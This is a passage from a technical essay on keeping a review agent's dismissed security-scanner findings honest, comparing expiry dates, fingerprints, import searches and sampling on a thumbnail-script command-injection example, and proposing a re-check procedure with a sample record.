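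Sampling can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated, and it lets a team estimate how many errors the other rules miss. But it is a poor way to find any particular error. If a team re-checks 20 of its 1,000 dismissals each month, a given record has a 2% chance of being selected in any month and about a 22% chance over a year. The work is modest, at 240 re-checks a year, or 60 hours if each takes 15 minutes.

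### The four rules on the tools/ example

Suppose the web shop's agent dismissed the thumbnail warning on 1 March 2026. On 1 November, 245 days later, a developer proposes the import in server/upload.py, and the change goes live that day unless something stops it.

**Date.** With a 90-day limit, the agent re-checks the dismissal on 30 May and 28 August and correctly renews it both times. The next re-check is due on 26 November, when strangers will have been able to attack the server for 25 days. The agent will find the import if it searches the whole repository again, but if it reads only the thumbnail script, it will probably renew the dismissal a third time. With a 30-day limit, the agent would have re-checked the finding eight times before the import, and the next re-check would happen to fall on 26 November too. On average, though, a 30-day limit leaves such a flaw open for 15 days and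 a 90-day limit for 45.

**Change.** The fingerprint comes from the flagged line and its context in tools/thumbnail.py. Nobody has edited that file, so the fingerprint is the same on 2 November as it was in March, and the dismissal stays in force. A count like ESLint's or a rule like Rust's `expect` would not reopen it either, because there is still one finding and the scanner still produces the expected warning. The company could reopen every dismissal after every change, but at ten changes a day this finding alone would have been re-checked about 2,450 times by November.

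The search prints the new import line and blocks the change from going live. The developer learns that a dismissal depended on nobody importing the script, and can make the script handle file names safely before the server uses it.

**Sample.** With 20 re-checks a month, the dismissal will most likely not come up for years.

The import search wins this comparison partly because the example suits it. With other errors, the order changes.

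| What goes wrong | 90-day date | Fingerprint | Import search | Monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server imports the script | Caught after 25 days | Missed | Caught before release | 22% chance within a year |
| A nightly job on the server ran the script from the start | Caught on 30 May, if the re-check covers the server's jobs | Missed | Missed | 22% chance within a year, on the same condition |
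| A developer edits the flagged line so that it reads file names from customers' emails | Caught at the next date | Caught at once, if the edit changes the fingerprint | Missed | 22% chance within a year |

The import search and the fingerprint take little enough compute to run on every change, and they catch different errors. Records still need an expiry date for the errors both checks miss, but it can be later if the checks cover the most likely changes. Re-checking the sample then shows whether the combination is working.

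### How to judge a finding again

A rule that reopens a finding helps only if the re-check that follows is sound. The PCI Security Standards Council's procedure for disputed scan findings would also suit agents. The scanning vendor first tries to confirm the customer's claim by examining the system remotely, and relies on written evidence only if that isn't possible. The evidence should come from the system itself, such as configuration files or lists of installed patches, and the customer should describe when, where and how they obtained it. A qualified engineer decides the dispute and is named in the report. The vendor also may not exclude a vulnerability from a scan just because the customer has some other protection against it.

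For an agent, the steps could be these:

1. The software marks the record as under review. It gives a new session the finding, the current code and the means to search it, but not the old verdict.
2. The session receives the stored reason as a question, such as "Which code runs tools/thumbnail.py, and where do the file names come from?" It collects evidence and writes a verdict.
3. The software then reveals the old record, and a separate model call checks each of its claims against the evidence.
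4. If the verdicts agree, the software saves the new evidence and a new date. If they differ, a person decides.

Qualys does the opposite at the first step. When a finding returns, Qualys marks it in the list as having an expired false positive. This helps a busy reviewer find the earlier records, but it also reveals the old answer before they have looked at the finding.

Experiments support some of these choices better than others.

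| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Check stored claims in a separate call | Experiment: Liu and Gao measured a clear gain for one model and a gain that could be chance for another |
| Withhold the old verdict at first | Indirect: verdict labels lowered some models' detection rates, but judging before seeing the notes gained little |
| Search again for evidence | Indirect: in Tsegai and colleagues' tests, agents that reviewed their own verdicts in the same session made more errors than they corrected |
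| Keep the scope narrow | Observation: most of the growing suppressions that Hu and colleagues found covered a whole file |
| Turn the reason into a question | Reasoning only |
| Log every hidden finding | Reasoning and industry practice |
| Set expiry dates and draw samples | Theory and industry practice |

No study appears to have compared how many real problems the same agent misses with and without expiry dates. Withholding the verdict could also deprive the agent of useful information, since correct notes helped one of Liu and Gao's models. Rewording the stored reason as a question is meant to keep that benefit, but nobody seems to have tested this on dismissals.

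Visible logging lets people see what the rules hide without asking. In securescan, the summary of each change can include an optional line with the number of findings hidden by comments, configuration rules and the baseline. If the number of findings hidden by one rule jumped from 3 to 50 in a week, someone would have a reason to read that rule.

### Objections to expiry

#### The alerts come back

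Expiry brings back noise that a team has already worked to remove. Halo Security's *How to Prepare for Your First PCI ASV Scan* describes merchants who dispute the same five findings every quarter, and says a good vendor carries its decisions over from one scan to the next. Halo sells these scans, and its advice seems to conflict with the Council's rule, but the complaint about repeated disputes is reasonable.

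The domain name system shows how much repeated work forgetting can cause. Wessels and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which the servers for one domain returned only failures. Queries for that domain rose from about 50 a second to 60,000 because other servers kept retrying. When Facebook's servers were unreachable for six hours that year, queries to the infrastructure behind .com and .net rose from 7,000 a second to 900,000. The comparison is loose because scanners don't retry thousands of times a second, but it shows why dismissals shouldn't expire after a few minutes.

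A team can stagger expiry dates so that dismissed findings don't all return at once. If it dismisses 1,000 findings on the day it adopts a scanner and gives each one 90 days, they will all return on the same day. Spreading the expiry dates over 90 days would bring back about 11 a day. An agent can also do the first re-check and pass to people only the findings where its verdict differs from the stored dismissal. If that happened in 5% of the 4,060 yearly re-checks, people would see about four a week, but they would not see any mistaken dismissal that the agent repeated.

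#### People renew without reading

Two scanning vendors make it easy to resubmit the same evidence. Alert Logic's *PCI Scan Disputes* describes a "Prefill" option that reuses the comments and evidence from an earlier dispute, and Tenable's *Clone a Dispute to an Attestation* explains how to copy a dispute from an earlier submission. This saves typing when nothing has changed, but it also lets a customer send last quarter's evidence without checking whether it still holds, which leaves the vendor's engineer as the only check. Careless renewal can be worse than having no expiry date, because it makes an old dismissal look recently checked.

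Software can make it harder to renew a dismissal without re-checking it, either by rejecting evidence older than the last expiry date or by running the search itself and attaching the result. A team could also measure how often this happens by mixing 20 findings it knows are real into a batch of renewals. If reviewers renewed 12 of them, the expiry dates would be giving much less protection than the records suggested. An agent needs the same test, since it can copy an old reason even faster than a person can.

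#### Testable reasons are hard to write

Many reasons for a dismissal can't be checked with a search command. A script can often check whether code runs in production by reading the files that control deployment, but a claim that data come from a trusted service is harder to check because the service may belong to another company. A badly chosen test also creates noise, and developers who keep running into it will ask for a way around it, as ESLint's users did.

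A partial test is still useful. The import search covers only one way the thumbnail script could become dangerous, but it is a likely one. Where no test is possible, the record can have an early expiry date, or a model can compare the written reason with current evidence, though this check is subject to the error rates found in the experiments. Sometimes removing the problem is quicker. A developer could probably change the thumbnail script to pass the file name separately from the command in less time than it takes to write and maintain a careful dismissal.

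### A sample record

The record below covers one finding instead of a whole folder. It appears as it would on 1 November 2026, just after the import search blocked the developer's change. The software should refuse to save a dismissal that has neither a test nor an expiry date, because anyone planting a false note would prefer to omit both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Command injection in tools/thumbnail.py, line 42 |
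| Status | Under review since 1 November 2026 |
| Last verdict | Not a problem |
| Reason | Only developers run this script, by hand, on their own machines, with file names they choose themselves |
| Test | On every proposed change, the import search runs without an error and finds nothing |
| Evidence | 28 August 2026: import search of the full repository, no matches; list of the server's scheduled jobs, no mention of the script |
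| Not checked | Programs that assemble the script's name while running |
| Judged by | Review agent, in a new session without access to the earlier verdict |
| Scope | This finding only, while its rule, file path and fingerprint stay the same |
| First judged | 1 March 2026 |
| Re-checked | 30 May and 28 August 2026, same verdict both times |
| Expires | 26 November 2026; copies and summaries keep this date |
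| Log | Hidden in 35 weekly scans |
| Reopened because | server/upload.py, line 3, imports tools.thumbnail |
| Next step | New session judges the finding from the current code; a person decides if the verdict changes |
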